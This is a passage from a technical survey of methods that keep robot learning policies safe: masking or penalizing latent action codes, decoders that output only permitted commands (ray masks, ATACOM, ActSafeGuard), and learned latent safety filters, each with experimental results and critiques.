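SAFER also restricts codes to a fixed box, which Slack and colleagues set using labeled data. Their decoder is invertible, so they can compute the code that would have produced any recorded command. They shrink a large box until the share of unsafe commands, among recorded commands whose codes fall inside it, is no higher than a chosen limit, usually 15 percent. When they drew random codes from boxes made with various limits, the share of unsafe commands generally stayed within the limit. As with LSPC, this test does not cover a policy that searches the box for codes that earn high reward.

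Slack and colleagues also argue that some box contains only safe codes, provided that every state has a safe command and that the decoder makes every safe command much more likely than any unsafe one. The second assumption is very strong, and the argument has a gap even if that assumption holds. A command's probability density depends on how close its code is to zero and on how much the decoder stretches the space there. For example, if a one-dimensional decoder stretches the space tenfold around code 0 and not at all around code 1, the command at code 0 has a density of 0.04 and the command at code 1 has a density of 0.24. The more likely command is then farther from zero, so a box around zero could admit the unsafe command and exclude the safe one.

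The researchers built 40 simulated grasping tasks modeled on the board game Operation. A robot arm has to lift an object out of a container, and touching the container counts as a violation. A scripted controller with added noise generated a million steps of recordings. Each method had 50,000 steps to learn each of six harder tasks. The methods included PARROT, an earlier method that uses a similar decoder but trains it only on safe and successful recordings, and SAC, a standard learning algorithm that chooses commands directly.

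SAFER committed 2,840 violations over the six tasks, about 1 percent of all steps, while SAC committed 9,656 and PARROT 10,539. PARROT committed more violations than SAC on three of the six tasks, so a code space learned from good examples alone was sometimes more dangerous than no code space. SAFER also succeeded more often than PARROT on every task (e.g. 87 percent against 13 on the second). The difference in violations was negligible on two tasks (10 against 13 on one, and 455 against 541 on the other, with very large variation between runs).

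Two further tests show that the safety variable and the unsafe examples depend on each other. Violations rose to 18,481 when Slack and colleagues kept the variable but trained only on safe, successful recordings. When they kept the unsafe examples and removed the variable, success never passed 10 percent on the two tasks they tried. The box may account for part of SAFER's advantage in the first test, since Slack and colleagues describe the calibration only for SAFER.

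One drawback is that someone has to collect and label unsafe examples. Touching a plastic container in a simulator is harmless, but for a robot working next to people, the unsafe examples would have to come from simulation or past accidents.

### Scoring each code in the current state

A designer can also leave the codes unrestricted and estimate the danger of each one when choosing among them. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, did this with codes that each stand for ten consecutive commands. Their decoder takes only the code as input, so a given code produces the same distribution of commands in every state. All information about the state has to come from a risk predictor, a network that estimates the probability of a violation from the state and the code.

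Labeling the training data for this network is harder than it seems. If the robot falls within the next ten steps, the pair of state and code is clearly unsafe. But if it doesn't fall, it may already be tipping over and hit the ground at step eleven. Zhang and Guo therefore treat these other pairs as unlabeled instead of safe. They assume that a share p of all cases is unsafe and minimize

p · L₁(unsafe) + max{ 0, L₀(unlabeled) − p · L₀(unsafe) },

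where L₁ is the average loss when the correct label is "unsafe" and L₀ the average loss when it is "safe". The subtraction corrects for the unsafe cases hidden among the unlabeled ones.

To choose a code, the robot draws 512 candidates from a bell curve supplied by the policy, scores them, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, and fits a new bell curve to those. After six rounds of this, it draws its code from the final curve. The reward affects the choice only through the policy's starting curve. The method is closer to a penalty than to a mask in that it has no risk threshold, so the robot still executes one of the candidates even if all of them are dangerous.

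Zhang and Guo tested the method, SSkP, on four simulated robots that had to move without falling over or hitting their heads. They scored each method by dividing its average reward per step by its number of violations during a million steps of training. SSkP scored highest on three of the robots, although on the humanoid it scored 0.72 and the next best method scored 0.71. On the four-legged Ant, SSkP scored 23.5 and SMBPO, a method that predicts unsafe states with a learned model of the dynamics, scored 28.7. SMBPO barely learned to move on that robot, so its score shows a weakness of the measure, which can give a high ratio to an agent that attempts little and seldom falls.

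The ablations are more informative because they isolate the effect of the risk predictor. On two robots, Zhang and Guo removed the predictor but kept the codes, the decoder and the demonstrations, and performance dropped substantially. Using the predictor for one round of selection instead of six gave results in between. At least in these simulations, estimating a code's risk in the current state improved performance beyond what the code space alone provided.

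### Training the decoder to avoid danger

Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, used a physical two-armed robot on wheels that accepts commands with 17 components. They trained the decoder in a crude simulator, where each scene took less than 20 minutes to build, and then let the robot learn its tasks in the real world by choosing codes. A code has several parts, each with a few possible values, and each part is supposed to control one aspect of the situation, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera. The decoder receives a reward when another network can predict a part of the code from the aspect it controls. After the decoder is trained, the robot can still choose any code.

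Safety enters through an additional reward at each simulated step:

−0.01 ‖u‖² − 0.1 ‖u − u′‖² − 0.2 · [collision] − 0.05 · [excessive force],

where u′ is the previous command and each bracket is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The first two terms discourage large and abrupt commands.

The reward for recognizable codes can still outweigh these penalties. If a part of the code has four values and a learned network guesses which one was used, making that part perfectly recognizable instead of unrecognizable can raise the reward by up to 1.39 per step (the natural logarithm of 4), while the penalty for a collision is only 0.2. So the objective doesn't prevent the decoder from keeping a code that collides if the collision makes the code much easier to recognize.

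In practice the robot had few accidents. The researchers compared the method with two others that learn to choose commands directly. SERL learns from scratch on the real robot, while RLPD also uses data from a simulation of the same task. Each method trained for 50 minutes per task and was then tested over ten attempts.

| Task (violations in training / successes in 10 attempts) | SLAC | SERL | RLPD |
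|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 1 / 9 | 8 / 0 | 34 / 4 |
| Wipe it with an obstacle in the way | 4 / 8 | 22 / 0 | 37 / 2 |
| Push trash onto a tray | 0 / 9 | 6 / 0 | 26 / 3 |
| Sweep trash into a bag | 0 / 7 | 9 / 0 | 33 / 0 |

SLAC had 5 violations in total, SERL had 45 and RLPD had 130. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of SLAC's safety penalty. The ablations in this extended version of the work remove the separation of the code into parts, the long duration of each code and two features of the learning algorithm, but none removes the penalty. The reward for the real tasks also penalized collisions and large forces, which also discouraged SLAC's policy from choosing codes that caused them.

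The duration of the codes alone could explain much of the difference. Each code runs for 50 steps, or five seconds, so SLAC selected about 600 codes in the time that SERL and RLPD selected 30,000 commands. Early in training, a policy that picks a new command at random ten times per second jerks the arms around, while one that picks a new code every five seconds produces motions the decoder has already learned. A decoder trained without the penalty might therefore have avoided some of the same accidents, but only a run with such a decoder would show how many.

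Four of SLAC's five violations happened in the task with the obstacle. The decoder could not have learned to avoid it, because the simulated training scene had a whiteboard but no obstacle, and the decoder's inputs cover only the robot's joints, its previous command, and its distance from, angle to and contact with the board. Only the policy, which receives the camera image, could steer around the obstacle, and it was still learning. The counts are too small to prove that this caused the violations, but we would expect such violations when a constraint is built into a decoder with limited inputs.

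### Can the same methods restrict codes learned from video?

Each of these decoders learned what was dangerous from data that ordinary video does not contain. LSPC needs a cost for every recorded command, SAFER needs commands labeled safe or unsafe, and SSkP needs demonstrations with recorded violations. SLAC uses a simulator that records every collision and excessive force. A video of somebody clearing a table has no commands or costs and probably shows few accidents, so a code space learned from it starts with even less information than PARROT had.

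A designer could add the missing information when training the decoder of a video-trained system, which needs some robot recordings anyway. If these recordings were labeled with safety costs, LSPC's weights could make the decoder favor safer commands. This might not work for codes that nearly always stand for something dangerous in the videos, because the recordings would contain hardly any safe commands for the decoder to learn for those codes, and its output could be unpredictable. SAFER's results also suggest that the recordings should include failures, but developers usually collect successful demonstrations.

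Research on video-derived codes also uses masks, but not to forbid actions. *Segment to Focus* (2026) uses them to keep latent action codes from absorbing background motion. Its method, MaskLAM, finds the pixels that belong to the robot or person with a pretrained segmentation network, and trains the forward model to predict only those. The codes then describe the agent's motion better and need fewer labeled commands for decoding. Because the mask applies to pixels, every code remains available. The mask could also make a safety check harder, because a forward model trained to predict only the gripper isn't trained to predict what happens to the glass.

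As of December 2026, a limited search of research papers found no experiment that tries to prevent unsafe behavior by masking or penalizing codes learned from unlabeled video. It also found no direct comparison between restricting such codes and restricting the commands they decode to. The search mostly found command filters. *VLSA* (2025), for example, describes a barrier filter for vision-language-action models.

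The nearest thing to a direct comparison is between SSkP and Recovery RL, which also learns about danger from demonstrations. Recovery RL lets the policy choose individual commands and switches to a separate recovery policy when the situation looks risky, so it is a learned form of replacement at the level of commands. Zhang and Guo report that SSkP earned more reward with fewer violations on all four robots. On Ant, its ratio of reward to violations was 23.5, against 13.1 for Recovery RL. However, SSkP also explored in sequences of ten commands learned from the demonstrations, which may have helped regardless of where the risk check was applied. A fair test would give the same video-trained policy either a mask or a command filter, with the same definition of danger, and then change the lighting or the camera.

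## Can a decoder be built so that every code gives a permitted command?

LSPC and SLAC trained their decoders to make dangerous commands less likely. A stricter design ends the chain with a map M that can only output commands from the safe command set:

u = M(s, z), with M(s, z) in U(s) for every code z.

The safe code set then contains every code in every state, so no options need to be masked from the policy. The designer states the constraint in terms of commands, because M is built from U(s). If retraining or a change of lighting changes what the codes mean, the robot may do the wrong thing, but it still can't execute a forbidden command.

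### Stretching the codes over the safe set

The simplest such map is the rescaling that Krasowski and colleagues use for continuous masking. If the policy outputs a number z between z₋ and z₊, and the safe commands run from u₋ to u₊, the command is

u = u₋ + (z − z₋) · (u₊ − u₋) / (z₊ − z₋).

A robot with several commands applies the formula to each one separately. For the gripper at 7 cm, z runs from −4 to 4 and the safe commands from −4 to +2, so the formula becomes u = 0.75z − 1. A policy output of 4 gives +2, and 3 gives +1.25. An output of 0, which keeps the gripper still when it is far from the glass, now gives −1 and makes it back away. Krasowski and colleagues' condition that both ranges share a center prevents this shift. But at 9 cm, the only safe range centered on 0 is the single command 0, so the gripper could never leave.

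Boxes also fit badly when commands interact. A drone with two rotors climbs according to the sum of its thrusts and turns according to their difference, so its safe thrusts may form a thin diagonal strip that contains only tiny boxes. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Excluding the Irrelevant* that the search for a safe box often had no solution on such a drone. They developed two maps for convex safe sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points.

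Their ray mask pulls each proposal toward the center c of the safe set:

u = c + (distance from c to the edge of the safe set) / (distance from c to the edge of the full range) · (z − c),

with both distances measured in the direction of z. At 7 cm the center is −1. For z = 3, the safe edge is 3 cm from the center and the edge of the full range is 5 cm away, so u = −1 + (3/5) · 4 = 1.4. For z = −2 the two edges coincide at −4, and the command stays at −2. The map is one-to-one, so the policy can still reach every safe command.

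The generator mask needs a zonotope, a convex shape obtained by adding up line segments called generators. The policy outputs one number between −1 and 1 for each generator, and these numbers form the code z:

u = c + Gz,

where the columns of G are the generators. The gripper needs only one. The code 0.5 then means +2 at 3 cm, +0.5 at 7 cm and −1 at 9 cm, which turns an advance into a retreat although the code has not changed. With more generators than commands, different codes can also give the same command. If a drone's generators are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), the codes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both produce the thrusts (1, 0) relative to the center.

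Stolz and colleagues note that actions in generator space usually have no intuitive interpretation. They therefore treat the mask as part of the policy, so that the environment receives ordinary commands. Someone reading a log of the codes would also need c and G at each step to tell what the robot had done.

They tested the maps on four simulated tasks with the learning algorithm PPO. In Seeker, a point has to reach a goal behind an obstacle. In two other tasks, a drone has to hover. In the fourth, a two-legged walker has to keep the combined size of its six joint commands under a power limit. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

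| Method | Seeker | Drone in a plane | Drone in 3D | Walker | Training time, walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −71 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 | 0.35 hours |
| Random safe replacement | −60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 | 0.88 hours |
| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 | 0.96 hours |
| Generator mask | 19 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 | 0.56 hours |

On the drones, the maps did no better than replacing unsafe commands at random. They helped much more in Seeker and on the walker, although results there varied widely between runs. The walker's power limit is the same in every state, so that task tests the maps in higher dimensions but not their response to a changing safe set. The walker's zonotope had 36 generators for six commands, and Stolz and colleagues think this large code space explains why the generator mask did worse than the ray mask.

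Both maps guarantee that the command lies in the given set, whatever the policy outputs. Supplying that set is the hard part. For the drones, this required a model of the dynamics and a precomputed control invariant set, and at every step a solver looked for the largest zonotope of commands that kept the drone inside the invariant set. Finding this zonotope took most of the additional computing time. In Seeker, training took under 3 minutes without a mask, 42 minutes with the generator mask and 52 with the ray mask. Once the set is available, the generator mask needs one matrix multiplication, while the ray mask has to solve a small optimization problem to find the edge of a zonotope.

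Keeping the safe set convex also rules out some harmless moves. In Seeker, the solver forbids everything beyond a straight line touching the obstacle, so the agent cannot make those moves until it has gone far enough around the obstacle for the line to turn.

### Moving along the constraint surface

ATACOM, short for Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold, doesn't need to compute a safe set at each step. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, describe constraints by functions k(s) that must not exceed zero. They add a slack variable μ to each, which measures the remaining room, and require

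k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0.

The states and slacks that satisfy this equation form a surface. A robot that stays on this surface and keeps its slack nonnegative never violates the constraint.

For the gripper, k(x) = x − 9 and μ = 9 − x, so the surface is the line x + μ = 9. Let the policy control velocity instead of displacement. ATACOM makes the slack change at the rate α(μ)w, where w is an auxiliary control and α(μ) = exp(μ) − 1 in a simple version. Because α is zero when μ is zero, the slack cannot shrink any further at the limit. Staying on the line requires

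velocity + α(μ)w = 0,

which holds for every multiple of the direction (α(μ), −1). If we scale this direction to length one and multiply it by the policy's output z, the gripper's velocity is

velocity = z · α(μ) / √(1 + α(μ)²).

An output of 1 moves the gripper at 0.99 cm per second when it is 2 cm from the limit, at 0.54 when it is 0.5 cm away and at 0.10 when it is 0.1 cm away, and stops it at the limit. The gripper slows gradually, as it would with a barrier function, but ATACOM computes the velocity with matrix operations instead of solving an optimization problem.

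On a real robot the formula has two more terms. One cancels momentum and anything else that would carry the robot toward the limit without a command, and the other steers the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it over the limit. The designer must supply a model that is linear in the command, and constraint functions with known derivatives. Liu and colleagues take these functions as given, so the functions must already leave room to stop. Liu and colleagues prove that bounded disturbances cause only bounded violations, which is a weaker guarantee than no violations. The robot also needs at least as many independent commands as the number of limits it is touching.

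The constraint functions can be learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, an earlier ATACOM paper from 2022, models collision constraints with networks that estimate the distance to a surface. The map then keeps the robot outside the estimated surface, which may differ from the real one.

ATACOM lets the designer choose what the codes mean. In the gripper example, (−α(μ), 1) is an equally valid direction along the line, but it makes an output of 1 move the gripper away from the glass. Both choices are safe, but a policy could hardly learn if the software switched between them from step to step. Liu and colleagues therefore developed a method that varies the directions smoothly with the state. With it, a robot arm improved its air hockey policy by practicing on the real table.

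A smooth choice of directions does not always exist. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a spherical constraint surface, such as when a hand must stay on the surface of a ball. By the hairy-ball theorem, any continuous choice of direction along a sphere's surface must be zero somewhere, so no code can give a direction of movement at every point. They consider such cases rare in robotics.

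Their main concern is that the original ATACOM also slows retreats. In the gripper example, when the gripper is 0.1 cm from the limit, an output of −1 moves it back at only 0.10 cm per second, so a robot that gets close to a limit tends to stay there. Their version, ATACOM-DC, checks whether the proposed command would bring the robot closer to each limit, and ignores the limits it would move the robot away from. The gripper could then retreat at nearly full speed. In simulated control tasks, agents learned significantly faster with this change. It also preserves the original guarantee, given a perfect model.

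### ATACOM behind a pretrained policy

In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) placed ATACOM after two pretrained robot policies, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and the open-source model Octo. Neither policy was trained with the layer. The researchers chose the directions to preserve the original commands' meaning as far as possible, so that an output of "forward" would still move the robot forward where there was room. The policy ran at 15 Hz and the layer at 60 Hz, because the robot's distance from a limit can change faster than the policy produces new commands.

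On the physical arm, spheres covered the critical parts of the robot, and boxes enclosed the obstacles. The layer kept each sphere outside the boxes and inside the workspace. In three tasks that required putting objects in a box, all trajectories with the layer were safe, while π0 alone often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. The layer increased average completion time from 23 to 25 seconds. It lowered the success rate on the most cluttered task but raised it on the easiest one, because it stopped the gripper from pressing into the table and slipping out of position.

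Octo had to hit a puck into a goal in a simulated air hockey game. All its demonstrations had been safe, but it still violated the limits heavily without the layer. Adding the layer eliminated the violations, and success rates were similar. These results suggest that a policy can tolerate changes to its commands without retraining when the layer preserves their direction. However, the researchers drew the obstacle boxes themselves in the physical tests, so those tests provide little evidence of how the system would cope with perception errors.

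### Keeping each step of a flow inside the limits

Many recent robot policies produce commands by flow matching, in which a network turns random noise into an action chunk in small steps. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, insert the constraint into these steps. If x is the current draft of the chunk and d the step that the network proposes, the next draft is

x + min(1, α) · d,

where α is the fraction of d that would take the draft exactly to the nearest limit in that direction. (This α is unrelated to ATACOM's.) If the first draft is within the limits, every later one is too, so the guarantee is exact as long as the system draws its starting noise from the permitted set.

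With the gripper at 7 cm, suppose the noise starts at 0.5 and the network proposes five steps of 0.5, which would take it to +3. The first three steps give drafts of 1, 1.5 and 2. The scaling factor α is then zero, so the draft stays at 2. In one dimension this looks the same as projection. In two dimensions, if a draft at the limit gets a step that points forward and sideways, it loses the sideways part too, because α scales the whole step. To move the draft sideways there, the network has to learn to propose steps that run along the limit.

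Ma and colleagues therefore use the same scaling during training. When a step hits a limit, making it longer changes nothing, but turning it moves the end point along the limit, so the gradient trains the network to change the step's direction. In an ablation, they treated the scaling factor as a constant when computing gradients. Training could then push the network to correct errors with longer steps, which the scaling would shorten again. Success fell from 98 to 3 percent on a shoe-placing task with position and speed limits, and from 97 to 95 percent on a cup-placing task with only position limits.

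The designer has to write the limits as linear inequalities, which may depend on the current state. Finding α then takes one division per inequality, with no solver or extra network. The method also worked for a non-convex, L-shaped corridor, because it only needs to find where a straight step leaves the corridor.

In simulation, Ma and colleagues tested four two-armed tasks with 100 episodes each. Without the guard, π0.5 stayed within the position limits in 51 percent of steps, and Fast-WAM, a policy that also learns to predict video during training, in 23 percent. With the guard, both stayed within the limits in every step. Average success rose from 75 to 80 percent for π0.5 and remained at 82 to 83 percent for Fast-WAM.

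The researchers set the limits to the smallest and largest values in the demonstrations, so even a harmless command counted as a violation if it slightly exceeded a limit. The limits also don't account for obstacles. The perfect score therefore shows that the scaling works, but not that the commands avoid collisions.

GaugeFlow maps the whole permitted set onto a ball and trains the flow inside it, so every point in the ball corresponds to a permitted chunk. It averaged 75 percent success with π0.5 and 77 percent with Fast-WAM, below ActSafeGuard in both cases. Ma and colleagues think the new coordinates disrupt what the pretrained network has learned. GaugeFlow also requires a fixed permitted set, which rules out speed limits that depend on the current joint positions.

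### Learning the map

All of these constructions guarantee by formula that the output is permitted. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a network to do the mapping. It starts with a feasibility model, a program that checks whether a command is permitted in a given state. A first network, the feasibility policy, takes the state and a random code and outputs a command. Training pushes these outputs toward a uniform distribution over the permitted commands, so that the network covers all of them and rarely produces anything else. The method then freezes this network and trains a second one to do the task by choosing codes.

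The feasibility model only has to classify each command as permitted or not, so the permitted set can have any shape, including separate pieces. Suppose a post stands in front of the gripper, and the safe sideways commands run from −4 to −1 and from 1 to 4. A ray or generator mask can cover only one of these ranges. A learned map can cover both, and nearby codes can decode to commands that pass the post on different sides, which makes it easier for the policy to try each side.

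But such a map cannot be perfectly safe. An ordinary neural network computes a continuous function, so if one code gives −3 and another gives +3, some code between them gives 0, which hits the post. Training can only make the range of such codes very small. Theile and colleagues observed a few commands in the gap between permitted sets, and they state that their method offers no strict guarantee.

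As in latent action models, the training objective does not determine what each code means. If the network swapped z and −z in some states, random codes would still produce the same distribution of commands. Such swaps could make the task harder to learn, but they would not make any code less safe.

Theile and colleagues tested Action Mapping on a simulated seven-joint arm among up to 20 spherical obstacles, using a feasibility model that was exact for the next step. Agents with Action Mapping earned slightly more reward and violated the constraints less often than agents with projection. When the researchers also replaced any remaining forbidden command with standing still, the agents committed no violations and performed best of all.

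In a second task, an aircraft that could not stop had to collect targets between obstacles, and the feasibility model was only approximate. Action Mapping outperformed projection more clearly in this task than in the first. Each result comes from three training runs. Projection needed considerably more computing time in both tasks because it searches for a permitted command at every step, whereas the learned map needs only one pass through the network. However, the map must first be trained, which requires repeatedly querying the feasibility model.

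### Adding the map to a video-trained decoder

A designer could leave an existing decoder D unchanged and add one of the exact maps after it:

u = M(s, D(s, z)).

Every code then gives a permitted command, and the designer doesn't have to know what any code means. None of the experiments above used a decoder for codes learned from unlabeled video, but the maps need only the decoder's output. If the decoder produces a chunk of commands, the robot can apply the map to each one just before executing it, as Tölle and colleagues did at 60 Hz. If the decoder refines noise, as ViPRA's does, ActSafeGuard's scaling could go inside it. Randomness would then no longer be a safety problem, because every draw would end within the limits.

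The map's effect on the codes depends on how it is built. The table shows the gripper's displacement in centimeters for three of the four codes (D gives the same result as C at both positions). One ray mask measures from the center of the safe set and the other from the command 0.

| Position and code | Decoder alone | Projection | Ray mask from the center | Ray mask from standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
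| 7 cm, A | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| 7 cm, B | +3 | +2 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| 7 cm, C | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 9 cm, A | +0.5 | 0 | −1.17 | 0 |
| 9 cm, B | +3 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 9 cm, C | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Projection leaves A unchanged at 7 cm because +1.5 is already safe, while both ray masks shorten it. At 9 cm, the mask from the center keeps A and B distinct but turns them into retreats. The mask from standing still never reverses a command, but it makes A and B identical. At the limit, only standing still and retreating are permitted, so any map that keeps two forward codes distinct must turn at least one of them into a retreat.

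X-Safe, the filter for joint angles, measures its rays from the robot's current position for this reason. Beaudin and colleagues report that X-Safe altered commands in 54 percent of time steps in the cluttered bin, compared with 23 percent for RAIL, a filter that acts only when the proposed motion would cause a collision. The policy still succeeded more often with X-Safe (66 percent versus 53 percent), so frequent corrections that preserve the direction of motion don't necessarily harm a policy much.

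Compared with masking, the map can give the gripper finer control. At 8.5 cm, where a mask bans every advance, a ray mask from standing still turns B into +0.375. A map onto the safe set also works in states where every original code is unsafe, such as that of the gripper with momentum at 5 cm. The rescaling formula puts all four codes in its narrow safe range of +2 to about +2.33, although it turns C, normally a retreat of 2 cm, into an advance of about 2.1 cm. (The ray mask from standing still fails here, because standing still is not one of the safe commands.)

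These changes affect any component that relies on a code's original meaning. The forward model was trained on video in which each code produced its full motion. A planner that uses this model to choose codes would predict that B moves the gripper 3 cm from 7 cm, but the gripper would move only 1.5 cm. The planner would have to base its predictions on the corrected command or use a new forward model trained on recordings made with the map in place.

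The designer could also retrain the decoder with the map attached, using the recorded commands already needed to train the decoder. Ma and colleagues' ablation is a reason to try this when the limits change from step to step. A small decoder like UniVLA's would take little compute to retrain compared with the whole policy. The decoder could then learn to spread its codes over the commands still available near a limit, instead of mapping several codes to the same command.

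## How can a robot avoid harms that are hard to write as limits on commands?

A map that outputs only permitted commands is no safer than the permitted set it is given. Engineers can readily write down limits on speed, force and workspace, but "do not spill the bag" is much harder to express as a limit on commands.

Suppose a robot has to pick up an open bag of Skittles. It can lift the bag freely by the open end, but if it grips the closed end, the same upward motion can empty the candy onto the table. No fixed range of joint velocities separates these cases. A speed limit strict enough for the closed-end grip would slow every lift, and even a slow lift by that end may spill the candy.

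The safe command set U(s) still exists, because in each state some commands lead to a spill and others don't. But to compute it, a designer would need a formula for what counts as a spill and equations for how a soft bag, loose candy, a gripper and a table affect one another. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy argue that this would be extremely difficult even for someone who knew the position of every object. Barrier functions and exact maps require the same formula, so they don't remove the difficulty.

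### Could a code express the rule?

Latent action codes look promising here because they summarize visible changes, such as a spill. The inverse model receives the frames before and after an action, so it might assign one code to "the bag rises" and another to "the bag rises and candy falls out". A designer could then ban the second code in every state without writing equations that describe the bag.

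When the robot holds the bag by its closed end, the mask bans the spill code, so the policy picks the ordinary lifting code. The decoder has learned from recordings of lifts to turn this code into an upward hand motion, and the candy falls out anyway. The inverse model could tell the codes apart only because it had the later frame, but the policy has to choose before that frame exists. Both codes may also decode to the same command. Banning the lifting code as well would prevent the spill, but it would also prevent the harmless lift by the open end.

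A state-dependent mask could permit the lifting code with one grip and ban it with the other. To compute that mask, the robot has to predict what the decoded command will do to the bag, and if it can predict that, it can check the command directly.

### Latent shielding

Researchers have mostly taken this direct route. They train a world model on recorded camera images and the commands that went with them, so that it can predict the outcome of a proposed command. A classifier then labels that outcome as a failure or not. The predictions are latent states, not latent actions. The systems below allow or replace ordinary commands according to their predicted effect, and none of them masks an action code.

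*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced an early version called latent shielding. The agent learns its own model of the environment, whereas a classical shield needs a hand-built one. It also learns a network that labels latent states as safe or unsafe. Before each action, the shield samples 10 or 20 possible futures, two or six steps long depending on the task. If too many of them contain an unsafe state, the shield tries other actions to find a safe future. If it finds none, the agent acts at random.

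In one test, an agent saw an image of a grid world and had to reach targets without entering red squares. On a fixed map, the shielded agent committed 0.30 violations per test episode, compared with 2.25 for the same agent without a shield. On maps that changed between episodes, it committed 4.5, compared with 33.7 without the shield. The shield helped much less during training on the changing maps (14,018 violations against 15,309), since the agent has to enter unsafe states to learn what they look like. He and colleagues kept the shield off at the start of training because an untrained classifier might label every state unsafe, and the agent would then never explore enough to correct it.

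A comparison shield that could query the simulator had no violations on either kind of map. The latent shield's remaining violations therefore come from its learned model or from sampling too few futures. A shield that looks only a few steps ahead also cannot prevent an accident that becomes unavoidable before it comes within that range.

### Latent Safety Filters

Nakamura and colleagues replaced the short lookahead with a learned value that covers the whole future. In their Latent Safety Filter, an encoder E turns the camera image o into a latent state y = E(o), and learned dynamics f predict the next state y′ = f(y, u) for a command u. A failure classifier g(y) is positive for safe states and negative for failures. It learns from labeled images, so a person specifies the rule by marking the images that show spilled candy.

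As in the learned filter FAITH, but with the sign reversed, the safety value V(y) is the worst classifier output that will occur if the robot acts as safely as possible:

V(y) = min { g(y), max over u of V(f(y, u)) }.

Suppose g is 1 for an upright bag, 0.4 for a bag that has begun to tip, and −1 once candy is on the table. If every command available from the tipping state leads to a spill, the value V of that state is min(0.4, −1) = −1, even though nothing has fallen out yet. A network learns V by trial and error inside the world model, so this training causes no further real spills.

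At run time, the robot executes the proposed command u if V(f(y, u)) is above a small threshold. Otherwise it switches to a command from a second network, trained to keep V as high as possible. The switch can be abrupt, and *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) develops a version that corrects commands smoothly, as barrier filters do.

A system with codes could apply the same test through a state-dependent mask that permits code z when V(f(y, D(o, z))) is above the threshold.

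Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, a problem with a known exact solution. The filter, which received an overhead image and the car's heading, misclassified 2.4 percent of states. Most of these were safe states it called unsafe, while unsafe states it called safe made up 0.3 percent of all states. Its fallback commands kept the car out of the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting points where this was possible, compared with 246 for a filter given the car's exact position. When the world model's training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

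In the next task, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not to topple them, so a ban on collisions would have been the wrong rule. The arm toppled a block in 36 percent of 50 runs without the filter and in 20 percent with it, and it succeeded in all the other runs. In one recorded accident, the value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not flag the failure until step 28, when they were down.

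For the Skittles task, the researchers recorded 1,300 movements of a real arm, of which 1,000 were random, 150 were clean grasps and 150 were spills. They trained a policy to behave badly by demonstrating lifts from the closed end with bags that were sealed on the inside. On open bags, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those it lost a single Skittle. The filter did not change the result for a well-trained policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

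The filter's response also depended on the grip when a person steered the arm. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end, only slowed sideways movements with the same grip, and did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by the open end. A command limit could not have done this without information about the bag.

Changing the color of the Skittles bag or covering the table with a black cloth made no difference to the filter. But it failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognized these as candy bags but that the learned dynamics did not fit the stiffer bags. Such a filter can prevent only outcomes that its world model can predict, and the world model needs some recorded accidents to learn from.

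### Specifying a failure with a picture

The labels used to train a Latent Safety Filter determine the rule it enforces. AnySafe (Agrawal et al.) instead lets a user choose the rule at run time by supplying an image of the outcome to avoid, such as chocolates in one corner of a table. The filter encodes the image and treats every latent state similar enough to that encoding as a failure.

Similarity in the world model's own latent space was a poor guide because it also reflects features unrelated to the rule. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the failure projector, to map latent states into a space where the similarity of two images reflects how closely their objects' positions match. They trained the filter to avoid images drawn at random from the recordings. In the car task, a version without the projector misclassified 48 percent of unsafe states as safe, compared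 with 8 percent for the full system and 4 percent for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle.

AnySafe sets the threshold for how similar is too similar by conformal calibration, a statistical method that here uses pairs of images held back from training that should count as the same failure. With 99 such pairs and an accepted miss rate of 10 percent, the threshold is the 90th highest similarity among them. A new pair from the same source then has at least a 90 percent chance of reaching the threshold. This guarantees that the system recognizes most failures, but the robot may still fail to avoid them because the safety value is an approximation.

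Recalibrating the filter changes how far the robot stays from a failure, without any retraining. When the calibration pairs counted positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m of each other as the same failure, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. The researchers also compared AnySafe with three filters that each guarded one fixed region, using a real arm that swept chocolates across a table. When the user's image showed chocolates between two of these regions, only AnySafe detected the danger.

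AnySafe handles only images like those in the world model's training data. The projector also needs detailed labels, which in these tests were object positions. A projector trained on positions would presumably help little with a picture of a cracked egg, where the egg's position hardly matters.

### Hazards the camera cannot show

All these filters assume that the latent state contains the information that determines whether a situation is dangerous. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built two kitchen tasks in which an ordinary camera does not provide that information.

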